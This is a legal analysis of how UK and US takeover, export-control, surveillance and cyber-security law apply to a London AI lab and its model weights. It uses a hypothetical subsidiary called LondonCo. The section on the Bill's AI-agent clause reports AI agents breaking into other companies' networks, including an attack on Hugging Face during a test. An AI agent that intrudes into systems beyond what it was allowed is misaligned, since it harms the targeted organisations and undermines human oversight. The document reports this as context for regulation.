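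| Event | Trigger event? | Must the buyer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside company takes over the American parent | Yes | Yes, if the lab's work in the UK fits the AI definition |
| An investor buys 10 per cent of the parent and gets a board seat | Only if it gains material influence over policy | No |
| The parent moves its shares in the London company to another company in the group | Yes | Yes at present, if the work fits the definition |
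| The London company licenses its weights to an outside company | Yes | No |
| The parent appoints a new head of the lab | No | No |

The Act can require notification even for reorganisations within a corporate group. If Alphabet moved its DeepMind shares from one subsidiary to another, it would control DeepMind both before and after the move, because the Act treats shares held by a subsidiary as also belonging to its parent. But the subsidiary that received the shares would be gaining control for the first time, and would have to notify the government. Companies have complained about this for years because the ultimate owner stays the same.

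Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the system, announced in 2025 that the government would end mandatory notification for certain internal reorganisations, the law firm Ashurst reported. Macfarlanes noted that the March 2026 response gave no update on this plan, and Dechert still described it as an intention. Until the law changes, a reorganisation at a London AI lab can need approval. Even if it were exempt from notification, ministers might still be able to call it in for review.

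### What the Manchester order did

The University of Manchester had developed SCAMP, a vision-sensing camera chip that processes images on the sensor. It agreed to license the intellectual property in two versions, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. Under the licence, the company could use the technology to develop, make and sell products, but it was not buying the university, a subsidiary or the patents.

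The parties did not have to notify the government, because the deal concerned an asset. They did so voluntarily, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). On 20 July 2022 ministers made a final order stopping the licence, the first deal they had blocked under the Act.

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gave the government's public reasons briefly. It said the technology had both civilian and military applications, and that there was "potential" for someone to use it to build defence or technological capabilities which "may present national security risk" to the UK. The risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the Chinese company. The notice did not accuse the company of planning any particular misuse.

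Suppose LondonCo owned the weights of a frontier model and licensed a foreign company to run and retrain a copy. Ministers could call in the licence and block it, even if no shares changed hands, because the foreign company would acquire a right to use an asset and frontier models have both civilian and military uses.

The Manchester order is a weaker precedent for an American recipient because it concerned a company in a country that the British government regards as a security threat in several respects. To block a transfer to the United States, ministers would have to explain why it put Britain at risk when the two countries share intelligence and much of their defence technology. They might say that Britain would become dangerously dependent on a model it no longer controlled. It is hard to know how far they would go. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*,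 a September 2026 commentary by Dan Spacie, points to uncertainty about which capabilities a "sovereignty-minded" government will decide that Britain must control.

No published final order since the Manchester case appears to concern a frontier AI developer. This is not conclusive, because ministers can leave sensitive details out of a notice, and parties sometimes abandon a deal before ministers decide.

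### Whether export controls cover model weights

Unlike takeover powers, export controls do not require an acquisition, and they can apply when a company sends its own property to its own office abroad. Whether they apply depends on what the item is, where it is going and how it will be used there.

Most of Britain's export control rules are in the Export Control Order 2008, made under the Export Control Act 2002, and in a European regulation on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The three main lists cover military items, dual-use items that Britain controls in line with international agreements, and a smaller number of dual-use items that Britain has added itself. Exporting a listed item without a licence is an offence, and deliberate evasion is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

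The lists cover software and technology as well as physical goods. No entry appears to name model weights or set a capability threshold for AI models. In April 2024, Britain added several emerging technologies to its own list, including quantum computers and some technology for making advanced chips, but not trained models.

Weights also fit the general definitions rather badly. The dual-use rules define "software" as programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. "Technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, and a chatbot's weights don't obviously fit that definition either. The government could argue that the weights and the code form a single program, since neither is much use without the other. Nobody seems to have tested the point in a British court.

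A specialised model could still fall under an existing entry. If LondonCo retrained a model specifically to design missile parts, that model might well count as listed software or technology. The dual-use list also covers software specially designed or modified to create or control certain hacking tools, called "intrusion software", so a model built to do that might qualify. A general model such as Mythos would be much harder to describe that way, because it does many other things.

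UK export rules exempt most software and technology that is already in the public domain. If a developer has legally published a model's weights for anyone to download, requiring a licence to send another copy abroad would be pointless.

Where an entry applies, an electronic transfer, such as emailing a file to someone abroad, counts as an export. The dual-use rules also cover making software or technology available electronically to people outside the country, so a LondonCo engineer could export a controlled file by leaving it on a London server and giving a colleague in California the password. A phone call can also count if the caller reads out the relevant part of a controlled document or describes it closely enough to have the same effect.

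### End-use controls and the power to inform an exporter

Some export controls, called end-use controls, apply to items that are not on any control list, depending on what the recipient might do with them.

The first concerns weapons of mass destruction. An exporter needs a licence if the government has informed it that an item is or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them. An exporter that already knows of such a use has to contact the government before it sends anything, even if the government hasn't informed it.

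The second control covers military use in countries under an arms embargo. In 2022 Britain widened it to let ministers also require a licence for items meant for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and added China to the countries it covers. If LondonCo planned to send weights to a Chinese company that worked for the army, the government could tell LondonCo that it needed a licence and then refuse one.

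This power to inform is quick and needs no new legislation, and officials can use it on one company and one transaction. But they have to tie the export to weapons of mass destruction or to one of the military uses the rules define, so a general worry that Britain is losing a valuable model is not enough.

The definitions could also make it harder to apply end-use controls to model weights. These controls cover unlisted items, but only if they are goods, software or technology. A lab contesting a letter about its weights could argue that a file of numbers is none of these, though few companies would want to make that argument when the suspected end use was a weapons programme.

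### Showing technology to a foreigner in London

Under the US rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as sending it to that person's country. British law has no general equivalent. An export from Britain happens when something crosses the border, physically or electronically, or when someone abroad gets access to it.

LondonCo's British, American and Chinese researchers can therefore all look at the same source code in King's Cross without a British export licence. This would be true even if the code were on the dual-use list. LondonCo may still have good reasons, outside British export law, to keep the Chinese researcher away from the code.

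One narrow exception is that a person in Britain may need a licence to pass software or technology to someone else in Britain if they know, or the government has informed them, that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, and they have reason to believe that someone may use it abroad. This applies to any means of transfer, including conversation, and regardless of nationality.

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme comes closest to screening people by nationality. It requires some foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects to get security approval as part of their visa application, and exempts citizens of certain countries, including the United States. But it is an immigration check aimed mainly at universities, and doesn't require a private lab to get a licence each time it shows a file to an existing employee.

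If the Chinese researcher flew to Beijing with listed source code on his laptop, however, he would be exporting it. If he logged in from Beijing, LondonCo could be exporting it by giving him access. Ordinary model weights would still not be listed, but China is under the military end-use control, so if the government suspected a military use, it could inform LondonCo that the export needed a licence.

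### LondonCo copies new weights to California

Suppose LondonCo trains a new general-purpose model in a British data centre and wants to copy the weights to its parent's servers in California. A one-terabyte file would take about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

Export law can regulate the transfer because it is electronic and goes from Britain to another country. But the weights are not on any control list, so LondonCo doesn't need a licence on that ground. The end-use controls don't apply either, because the United States is not under a British arms embargo and nobody has linked the model to weapons of mass destruction. The government therefore has no proper basis for informing LondonCo that it needs a licence.

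Even adding model weights to Britain's main dual-use list might not stop a lab from sending a copy to the United States. A standing open licence lets exporters send most items on that list to the United States and several other friendly countries if they register and meet certain conditions. Ministers would have to exclude the new entry from this licence and any similar one.

If LondonCo's contract gives the parent ownership of the results, as such group contracts usually do, the parent probably has full rights in the weights before anyone copies them. Copying them gives the parent a more convenient file but no new right, so it would not be a trigger event under the NSI Act. Ministers might argue that the parent acquired its rights earlier, when LondonCo finished the training, and try to call in that acquisition. That would be a bold argument, because it would make every piece of research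 done for a foreign parent a possible acquisition.

If LondonCo owned the weights itself and assigned or licensed them to the parent, ministers would have a better case. The Act treats a parent as already holding whatever its subsidiary holds, but under section 10 a later transfer still counts as an acquisition if the same transfer between unrelated parties would be one. Ministers would then have to show that the parent could use the weights, or direct their use, to a greater extent than before. LondonCo's lawyers would say that the parent already controlled the weights through the directors it appointed. Ministers could reply that the parent could now sell LondonCo and keep the weights, which it could not have done before.

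Ministers would also need to find out in time. LondonCo has no duty to notify them of an asset deal, and they can't make an interim order until they have called in the transaction. If they heard about the plan beforehand, they could issue a call-in notice together with an interim order requiring LondonCo to keep the weights where they were. If they learned of it the day after the transfer, they could still order LondonCo to stop sending updates and perhaps to ask for the file back, but the parent would already have a working copy that British officials couldn't reach in practice.

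Ministers could close much of this gap without a new Act of Parliament by adding frontier model weights to Britain's own export list. The control would have to serve one of the purposes that the Export Control Act allows, which include protecting national security. LondonCo would then need a licence before sending the weights to anyone abroad, including its US owner. Frontier models would be difficult to define, because a threshold based on computing power would go out of date fairly quickly and one based on capability would require testing each model.

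Ministers could also make regulations under section 6 of the NSI Act to extend mandatory notification to assets. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. A parent might then need approval before taking ownership of weights from its London subsidiary, but a parent that had owned them from the start could still argue that it was acquiring nothing. An export control would avoid this problem because it would apply to sending the file, whoever owned it.

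Neither change would have much effect on a model trained in the United States. If LondonCo's researchers direct the training from King's Cross but the weights are first created on a server in California, LondonCo has no copy in Britain to export.

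## UK powers to give orders to communications and network operators

The takeover and export powers do not cover a lab that sells nothing and sends nothing abroad, even if it guards its weights badly. Two other areas of British law allow security orders to a company carrying on its ordinary business. One is surveillance law, which lets ministers give notices to telecommunications operators. The other covers the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals and power stations. Parliament wrote neither for AI labs, so whether they apply depends largely on whether a lab fits their definitions.

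### Two kinds of secret notice

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is Britain's main law on intercepting communications. It lets a Secretary of State, usually the Home Secretary, give telecommunications operators two relevant kinds of notice.

A minister can give an operator in the UK a national security notice, which requires it to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security. The steps can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively. Ministers can't use a notice mainly to obtain something for which the law requires a warrant.

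A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. For example, it can require the operator to build a system that can hand over a suspect's messages if the police later bring a warrant. Such a notice led to the government's dispute with Apple over encryption.

Both kinds of notice follow much the same procedure. Under section 255 of the Act, the minister must first consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The minister must find the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve it. A company that objects can refer all or part of the notice back to the minister. Under section 257, it doesn't have to comply with whatever it has referred until the minister has reviewed it. In 2024 Parliament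 barred companies from making changes during the review that would reduce the help they can already give.

The company and its staff may not reveal that a notice exists without the minister's permission, so no public record shows whether any AI lab in London has received one. Read literally, the ban would also stop LondonCo from telling its Delaware parent about a notice, even though the parent runs the access system that LondonCo might need to change. The minister would probably have to allow LondonCo to tell at least a few people in California.

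### Whether serving a model makes a lab a telecommunications operator

The *Investigatory Powers Act* defines a telecommunications operator as anyone who offers or provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled from it. In 2024 Parliament extended the definition to anyone who controls or provides a system wholly abroad that another person uses to serve people in the UK. The extension fits multinational groups in which an American company may own the servers while an affiliate deals with British customers.

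A chatbot's provider is arguably an operator under the Act. Under section 261, "communication" includes data of any description, and signals between a person and a thing. A question typed to Claude and its answer both seem to qualify. A telecommunications service can also consist of helping people to create, manage or store communications, and a chatbot drafts emails and keeps a history of conversations.

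*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* give this reading some support. They exclude from technical capability notices companies that provide a telecommunications service only in relation to banking, insurance, investment or other financial services. The exclusion would have little purpose unless the drafters thought that a bank's online service might otherwise count, and if it might, so might a chatbot.

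However, the Act describes a telecommunication system as one that exists to facilitate the transmission of communications. An AI company's servers exist mainly to compute answers, and they transmit data only to deliver those answers. If that were enough to make a company an operator, almost every business with a website would be one, and a court might doubt that Parliament intended that. The Home Office's guidance on communications data treats website and app providers as operators only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service.

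The wider reading is probably right for some products. ChatGPT's group chats, for example, let several people write to one another as well as to the model, which is ordinary messaging. But the company that provides ChatGPT isn't necessarily the one that employs researchers in London.

LondonCo may also be an operator because it controls an office network that carries its staff's emails and connects King's Cross to California. This network looks like a telecommunication system partly in the UK. The Act defines *public* telecommunication systems separately, which suggests that the plain term includes private ones. On this reading, nearly every sizeable employer in Britain would be an operator. This breadth is less of a concern because ministers would still have to justify each notice.

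### Whether a notice could require a lab to protect its weights

If MI5 learned that a foreign state was trying to steal the copy of the weights held in Britain, ministers might want LondonCo to move the copy to isolated machines and cut off one researcher's access during the investigation.

The Act's wording seems to allow a national security notice for this. The theft of a frontier model by a hostile state could plainly affect national security, and the Act lets the minister specify the steps. Its list of what a notice may require is not exhaustive. Under Part 9 of the Act, conduct that a notice requires is also lawful "for all purposes", which should protect LondonCo if the researcher sued over losing his access.

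LondonCo's lawyers would reply that the Act is a surveillance statute and that its general words should be read with that purpose in mind. The Act's examples concern helping the intelligence agencies and dealing with emergencies. When the Act went through Parliament, the government's illustrations were fairly modest, such as sending the agencies' communications along a safer route or keeping a pool of trusted staff to run sensitive services. Parliament also passed a separate law in 2021 to set security duties for phone and broadband networks, which it would hardly have needed if ministers could already set such standards by notice.

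That last argument is stronger against a permanent security regime than against an emergency order to one company. A Judicial Commissioner might well approve a short-term notice based on specific intelligence. A notice that made LondonCo vet all its researchers indefinitely would be harder to defend, because it would use a secret order to create something close to a regulatory system. The Home Office's *National security notices code of practice* sets out how officials should use the power, but no court appears to have ruled on a notice of either kind to an AI lab.

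A technical capability notice is much less suited to making LondonCo secure its weights. It can include duties about the security of a telecommunications service, but under section 253 of the Act, the obligations must relate to keeping it practicable for operators to help with surveillance warrants and similar authorisations. LondonCo can provide that help, for example by handing over a user's conversations, even if its weights are poorly secured.

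Technical capability notices reach further abroad, because ministers can give one to a company outside the UK and require it to act there. Since the 2024 changes, they can also give a notice to one operator to secure a capability at another, which would help with a group that splits its work between subsidiaries. Under the Act's enforcement provisions, a British court can enforce a notice against a company abroad only if the notice relates to interception or to communications data, meaning records such as who contacted whom and when.

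Ministers can send national security notices only to operators in the UK. They could send one to LondonCo, but it would protect the American copy of the weights only if LondonCo's staff could change who had access to that copy. Ministers can send other kinds of notice to California, but these have little to do with protecting weights.

### The network security rules already in force

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) work more openly. They require certain organisations to manage cyber risks to the systems their services depend on and to report serious incidents. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the regulations cover operators of essential services in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, and providers of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing.

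AI research isn't on the list, so LondonCo's team has no duties under the Regulations, but its parent might have some. The Regulations describe cloud computing as a digital service that gives access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini, easily fits this description. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services arguably fit too, because they give businesses metered use of models that run on shared hardware.

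The Regulations can apply to a cloud provider whose head office is abroad. If the provider offers its service in Britain and isn't a small business, it must nominate a representative in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates cloud providers, can deal with that representative.

The Regulations could therefore give some protection to weights on the servers used for British customers. Their definition of security includes the confidentiality of stored data, so stealing a copy of the weights from those servers would breach the security of the service. But the company chooses its own measures, as long as they are appropriate and proportionate. The duty also applies to the service that customers use, so it may not protect a lab's newest and most valuable models, which are often kept on research machines that customers do not yet use.

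### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in December 2026

Ministers introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 12 November 2025 to widen these rules. The Commons debated its remaining stages on 16 June 2026. MPs voted 255 to 77 against a new clause that would have required the government to publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Bill entered the Lords on 25 June and reached committee stage on 1 September, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

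The bill had apparently not become law by the start of December. On 30 November the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, and a day later IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming". Royal Assent would not bring the main duties into force immediately. ComplianceHub.Wiki expects them to take effect only around 2028, because ministers first have to consult and make secondary legislation.

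The Bill would bring in several kinds of company that a lab relies on, and perhaps some labs as well:

| Who the Bill would cover | What this means for LondonCo |
|---|---|
| Data centres of 1 megawatt or more that serve other organisations | The operator of the British centre that holds the weights would have duties if the site is large enough |
| Data centres of 10 megawatts or more that serve only their owner | LondonCo or its parent would have duties if it built a large centre for its own use |
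| Medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT | A contractor that looks after LondonCo's computers could have duties |
| Suppliers that a regulator designates as critical | The group company that sells the model to, say, an energy company could have duties |

A single rack of recent AI processors can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so ten racks would use about 1 megawatt. Most commercial data centres that host AI models would be well above that. But if LondonCo moved its copy of the weights to a server room in its own office, the 10-megawatt threshold would apply and the room would almost certainly fall outside the Bill, even though the weights were the same.

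Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* explains that DSIT and the communications regulator Ofcom would jointly regulate data centres. Regulated companies would have to report significant incidents within 24 hours, and regulators would get stronger powers to inspect them and issue enforcement notices.

These duties would fall on the data centre's operator, and the lab that rents its machines would not take them on by signing the lease. The operator would have to secure its buildings and its own systems. It would not decide which of LondonCo's researchers could copy the weights, and it might not know which customer's files were on which disk. If someone stole a researcher's password and used it to download the model, the operator could still have done everything the law required.

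### What ministers could direct, and whom

The Bill would also let ministers give binding directions for national security. Ministers could instruct regulators and regulated organisations to protect themselves properly against attack, isolate high-risk systems or improve their monitoring, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, a summary by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS. Felix's *Building a resilient nation* puts the maximum fine for breaking the new rules at £17 million or 4 per cent of global turnover.

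Ministers could use this power to order the operator of the British data centre to isolate the machines that hold LondonCo's copy of the weights. This would protect them whether or not LondonCo agreed. But ministers could not give LondonCo itself such an order unless it too had become a regulated organisation.

Felix points out that ministers could bring more organisations under the regime without another Act. In principle, they might add frontier AI developers, but this would have to fit the Bill's stated purpose. UK Parliament's page on the Bill describes that purpose as protecting systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". A model that hospitals used every day could meet that description more easily than an unreleased one on a research server. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*,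 the minister who answered questions about scope said that the government had deliberately kept it narrow to concentrate on services whose failure would put lives at risk.

Regulators are more likely to reach an American company by designating it a critical supplier, which they could do if trouble with its systems was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that an AI developer anywhere in the world could become a critical supplier because an energy company used its model, even if the company had only built on a model whose weights anyone can download. The claim about downloadable models is harder to accept, because a developer that publishes weights for anyone to use doesn't obviously supply anyone in particular. A regulator that did designate a lab would be concerned with its service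 to the energy company, so it would have little reason to ask about a research team in King's Cross.

In August 2026 ministers also floated a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Such a ban might lead a lab to improve its security to keep its British customers, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect the lab.

### The clause on AI agents

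On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The amendment followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' networks. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

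Critics disagree about how strong the clause is. Smith says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She also complains that the government introduced it so late that Parliament had very little time to examine it. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, argues in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the clause is far too weak. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but leaves near-miss reporting voluntary. When MPs debated the Bill in November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

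Both descriptions could be accurate, since a power to investigate incidents might include quite intrusive inspections and tests. But Miller describes a clause that applies when an agent gets out of control, so it would not seem to apply if a spy copied a model's weights and no agent had misbehaved.

### What no British statute requires

No UK Act sets security duties specifically for frontier AI developers. LondonCo has no general statutory duty to keep model weights on isolated machines, vet the people who can copy them or tell the government if someone steals them. Data protection law requires it to keep personal data secure, but most of what a lab wants to protect in a model is not personal data.

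The government has so far shown more interest in legislating in general than in a particular bill. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator. On 12 October ministers announced the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider law, and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services harmed by an AI system, not to the company that built it.

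Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Ben Lake, who led a Commons debate on 19 November, argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology. Ten days later AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. He called for developers to disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check their work, but proposed to pursue this through an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

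People who favour a British law say that labs won't open themselves to scrutiny unless they have to. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Narayan, the AI minister, argues that if the British state can't control technologies the country depends on, its voters can't either.

Smith mainly objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk making their developers hesitate. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures support her less than she suggests, because Britain had no frontier AI law, so other laws or commercial decisions must account for its 7 per cent. The EU had a comprehensive AI Act, and its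 figure was only four percentage points higher. However, a delay of even a few weeks in getting a model that finds software vulnerabilities could still be harmful.

Most of this argument is about what models do after release, and a comprehensive AI bill could easily pass without mentioning the security of model weights. The case for a separate security duty is that a lab suffers only part of the harm from a theft. It would lose a valuable product, but it wouldn't pay for the damage to every hospital or bank attacked with the stolen model. It may therefore spend less on security than the public would want, especially if it is racing competitors.

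A British duty that differed from the parent company's rules would also be burdensome to follow. A lab could respond by giving its London researchers less access to the newest models, or by moving the most sensitive jobs to California. Ministers have spent years persuading these companies to expand in London, so they have a reason to be slow to impose such a duty.

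## How US export controls follow model weights and staff to London

British law leaves a lab fairly free to decide who sees its models and where it keeps them. American export law can restrict both, even inside a London office, because it still applies to technology that has left the United States. In January 2025 the US government created a control specifically for the weights of frontier models, but it never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. Most American export requirements for a London team now depend on who will receive the technology and how they will use it.

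The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

### What makes an item subject to US rules

BIS can regulate an item only if it is "subject to the EAR", and BIS's *Part 734* gives the tests. An item is covered in any of these cases:

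- *It is in the United States.* This includes weights on a Californian server, whoever trained them.
- *It is of US origin.* An American model is still covered when someone copies it to a disk in London.
- *It is foreign-made but contains enough controlled US content.* BIS sets the limit as a percentage of the item's value.
- *It is the direct product of certain US technology or software.* The same applies if a factory or essential piece of equipment made the item and was itself such a product. Most of Nvidia's AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, but BIS can regulate them anywhere because the design and manufacture depend on US technology.

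None of these tests depends on who owns the company, so American ownership doesn't bring everything LondonCo makes under the EAR. But US Treasury sanctions on Iran and Cuba apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control, so they could stop LondonCo selling a model to an Iranian customer even if the EAR did not cover the model.

Published technology and software are mostly exempt, so BIS doesn't control weights that anyone can download. The exemption also covers research results that a lab intends to publish. Once the lab decides not to publish them, the ordinary tests apply.

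An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a licence. BIS lists the more sensitive items on its Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an ECCN. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99. They can usually go to Britain and most other countries without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

The origin test is hard to apply to AI models. If LondonCo's researchers train a model by remote connection on servers in California, the weights are in the United States, and sending them to London is an export. If they train it from scratch in a British data centre, the weights have never been in the United States, and LondonCo has a good argument that they are British. The hardest case is a model that the parent trained and LondonCo then retrained in Britain, which could be either a British product with American content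 or the same American model with some of its weights changed.

### How to calculate the American share

Suppose LondonCo writes a package of technical documents for a customer. The package is worth £100 million and draws on £15 million of controlled US technology, so the American share is 15 per cent.

The limit for most countries is 25 per cent, and an item at or below the limit is not subject to the EAR. LondonCo could therefore sell the package to a French company without a US licence. For a few embargoed destinations, such as Cuba and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent. The package exceeds that, so the EAR would apply to a sale there and LondonCo would almost certainly need a licence.

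The calculation counts only US content that would itself need a licence to go to the destination. If the £15 million of technology were EAR99, LondonCo could normally have sent it to France on its own without a licence, so the US share would be zero. For Cuba it would still be 15 per cent, because the embargo requires a licence for nearly everything. When deciding what to count, LondonCo ignores licence requirements that depend on the user or the intended use. It also leaves out US technology and source code that it used to design or produce software but did not include in the software itself.

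Before LondonCo can rely on the percentages, BIS requires it to file a one-time report on the technology and wait 30 days for objections. LondonCo also has to use market prices, even if its parent supplied the American part for free. That may be difficult for a frontier lab, because some of its most valuable technology has never been sold. A few kinds of item have no minimum. For example, foreign encryption technology is subject to the EAR if it incorporates any controlled US encryption technology.

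These details can decide whether LondonCo may sell a retrained model to a company that BIS has blacklisted. If the model is still American, it is subject to the EAR and LondonCo needs a licence. If it is a new British product and the American weights inside it are EAR99, it has no controlled content and LondonCo may not need one. However, BIS's special direct-product rules for certain blacklisted Chinese companies can cover items made on equipment derived from US technology. A British data centre full of Nvidia chips might well qualify, but BIS wrote these rules mainly to keep chips from Huawei and Chinese supercomputer builders.

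### How technology can be exported inside an office

The EAR's definitions cover what people show or tell each other as well as what they ship.

| Term | Meaning under the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States by any means | The parent sends weights from California to London |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | LondonCo copies those weights to a server in Paris |
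| Release | Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, by letting them inspect it or by telling them | An engineer explains the training code at a whiteboard |
| Deemed export | A release to a foreign person in the United States | The Chinese researcher visits California and reads the code |
| Deemed reexport | A release outside the United States to a foreign person from a third country | He reads the same code in King's Cross |
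| In-country transfer | A change of user or use within one foreign country | A British data centre puts its chips to a new use |

A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident, so a British citizen in London counts as one. But a British researcher reading American code there does not cause a deemed reexport, because that rule concerns people from countries other than the one where they see the technology. The parent company has already exported the code to Britain, and BIS does not treat the researcher's access as a second export.

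BIS treats the release to the Chinese researcher as a reexport to China. It determines nationality by a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in China who later became a British citizen counts as British.

The deemed rules cover technology and source code, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Weights aren't source code, but when BIS controlled them, it listed them as technology, which suggests that it would treat showing them to someone as a release. Few people could learn much from reading the weights, so in practice the rules matter more for training code and technical documents.

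### Encrypted files and trusted employees

Sending or storing an encrypted file abroad is not an export if the file is unclassified, it is strongly encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. The parent could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in a British data centre, with the keys in California, without exporting anything.

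The exclusion doesn't help if LondonCo's staff are meant to use the file. Giving someone a password or key that you know will let them see controlled technology requires the same permission as giving them the technology.

BIS also excludes some employees from the deemed reexport rule, provided the company itself is allowed to have the technology. LondonCo can share the technology with a worker whose country could receive it without a licence. It can also share the technology with permanent staff who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, a list of around three dozen US allies and partners, as long as they receive it in one of those countries or in the United States. A French or Japanese researcher in London would normally qualify.

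The Chinese researcher could qualify too, but LondonCo would have to do more. It would need procedures to keep the technology from forbidden countries and users, and he could see it only in the United States or a country where LondonCo operates. LondonCo would also have to meet one of several further conditions. For example, he could hold a British security clearance, or LondonCo could screen him itself, have him sign a non-disclosure agreement and keep records that BIS can ask to see.

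The screening checks for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel, a home or income there, and continuing contact with the country's nationals. BIS says that nationality alone does not bar anyone, but it presumes that an employee with such contacts might divert the technology. A researcher who flies to Chengdu every year to see his parents could easily fail, while a colleague with the same passport but no family left in China could pass.

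### The control on weights that never took effect

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office in January 2025. The rule mainly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created an entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published.

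The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI data-centre chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> suitable operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 25,000 of them would take nearly four months to reach the threshold. Few models had reached it by January 2025, but the leading labs were clearly about to.

The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country, but it included an exception for 18 allies and partners. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the UK among them. An American parent could probably have sent its weights to a London subsidiary without applying for a licence, if it met the exception's conditions.

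The rule also covered weights made abroad. If LondonCo had trained a large enough model in a British data centre on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights would have been subject to the EAR too, wherever LondonCo sent them. The rule applied to foreign models that someone had retrained or compressed as well. Nearly every frontier lab outside China uses such chips, so BIS would have gained jurisdiction over most closed frontier models in the world, including one that a wholly British company had built with British staff.

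Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 12 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). American allies and the AI industry had objected strongly to the rule.

The formal rescission took another 18 months. The official text of the EAR still contained the direct-product rule for weights in August 2026. A lab that sent weights abroad in that period was relying on a promise, and a cautious lawyer might have worried that a later administration would treat old transfers differently.

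The replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed ECCN 4E091, along with the direct-product rule for weights and the licence exception for allies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

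### How BIS classifies weights now

Nothing replaced ECCN 4E091, so the weights of a general-purpose model are most likely EAR99 if they are subject to the EAR at all. The parent can currently send a frontier model's weights to LondonCo without a US licence, and British law doesn't normally require a licence to send them back.

As under British law, a model built specifically for missile design or hacking could still fall under an existing entry.

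BIS classified model weights as technology in 2025. If a lab successfully argued that weights are neither technology nor software, they would fall outside the EAR altogether, but labs have little reason to pursue that argument while the EAR99 label burdens them so little.

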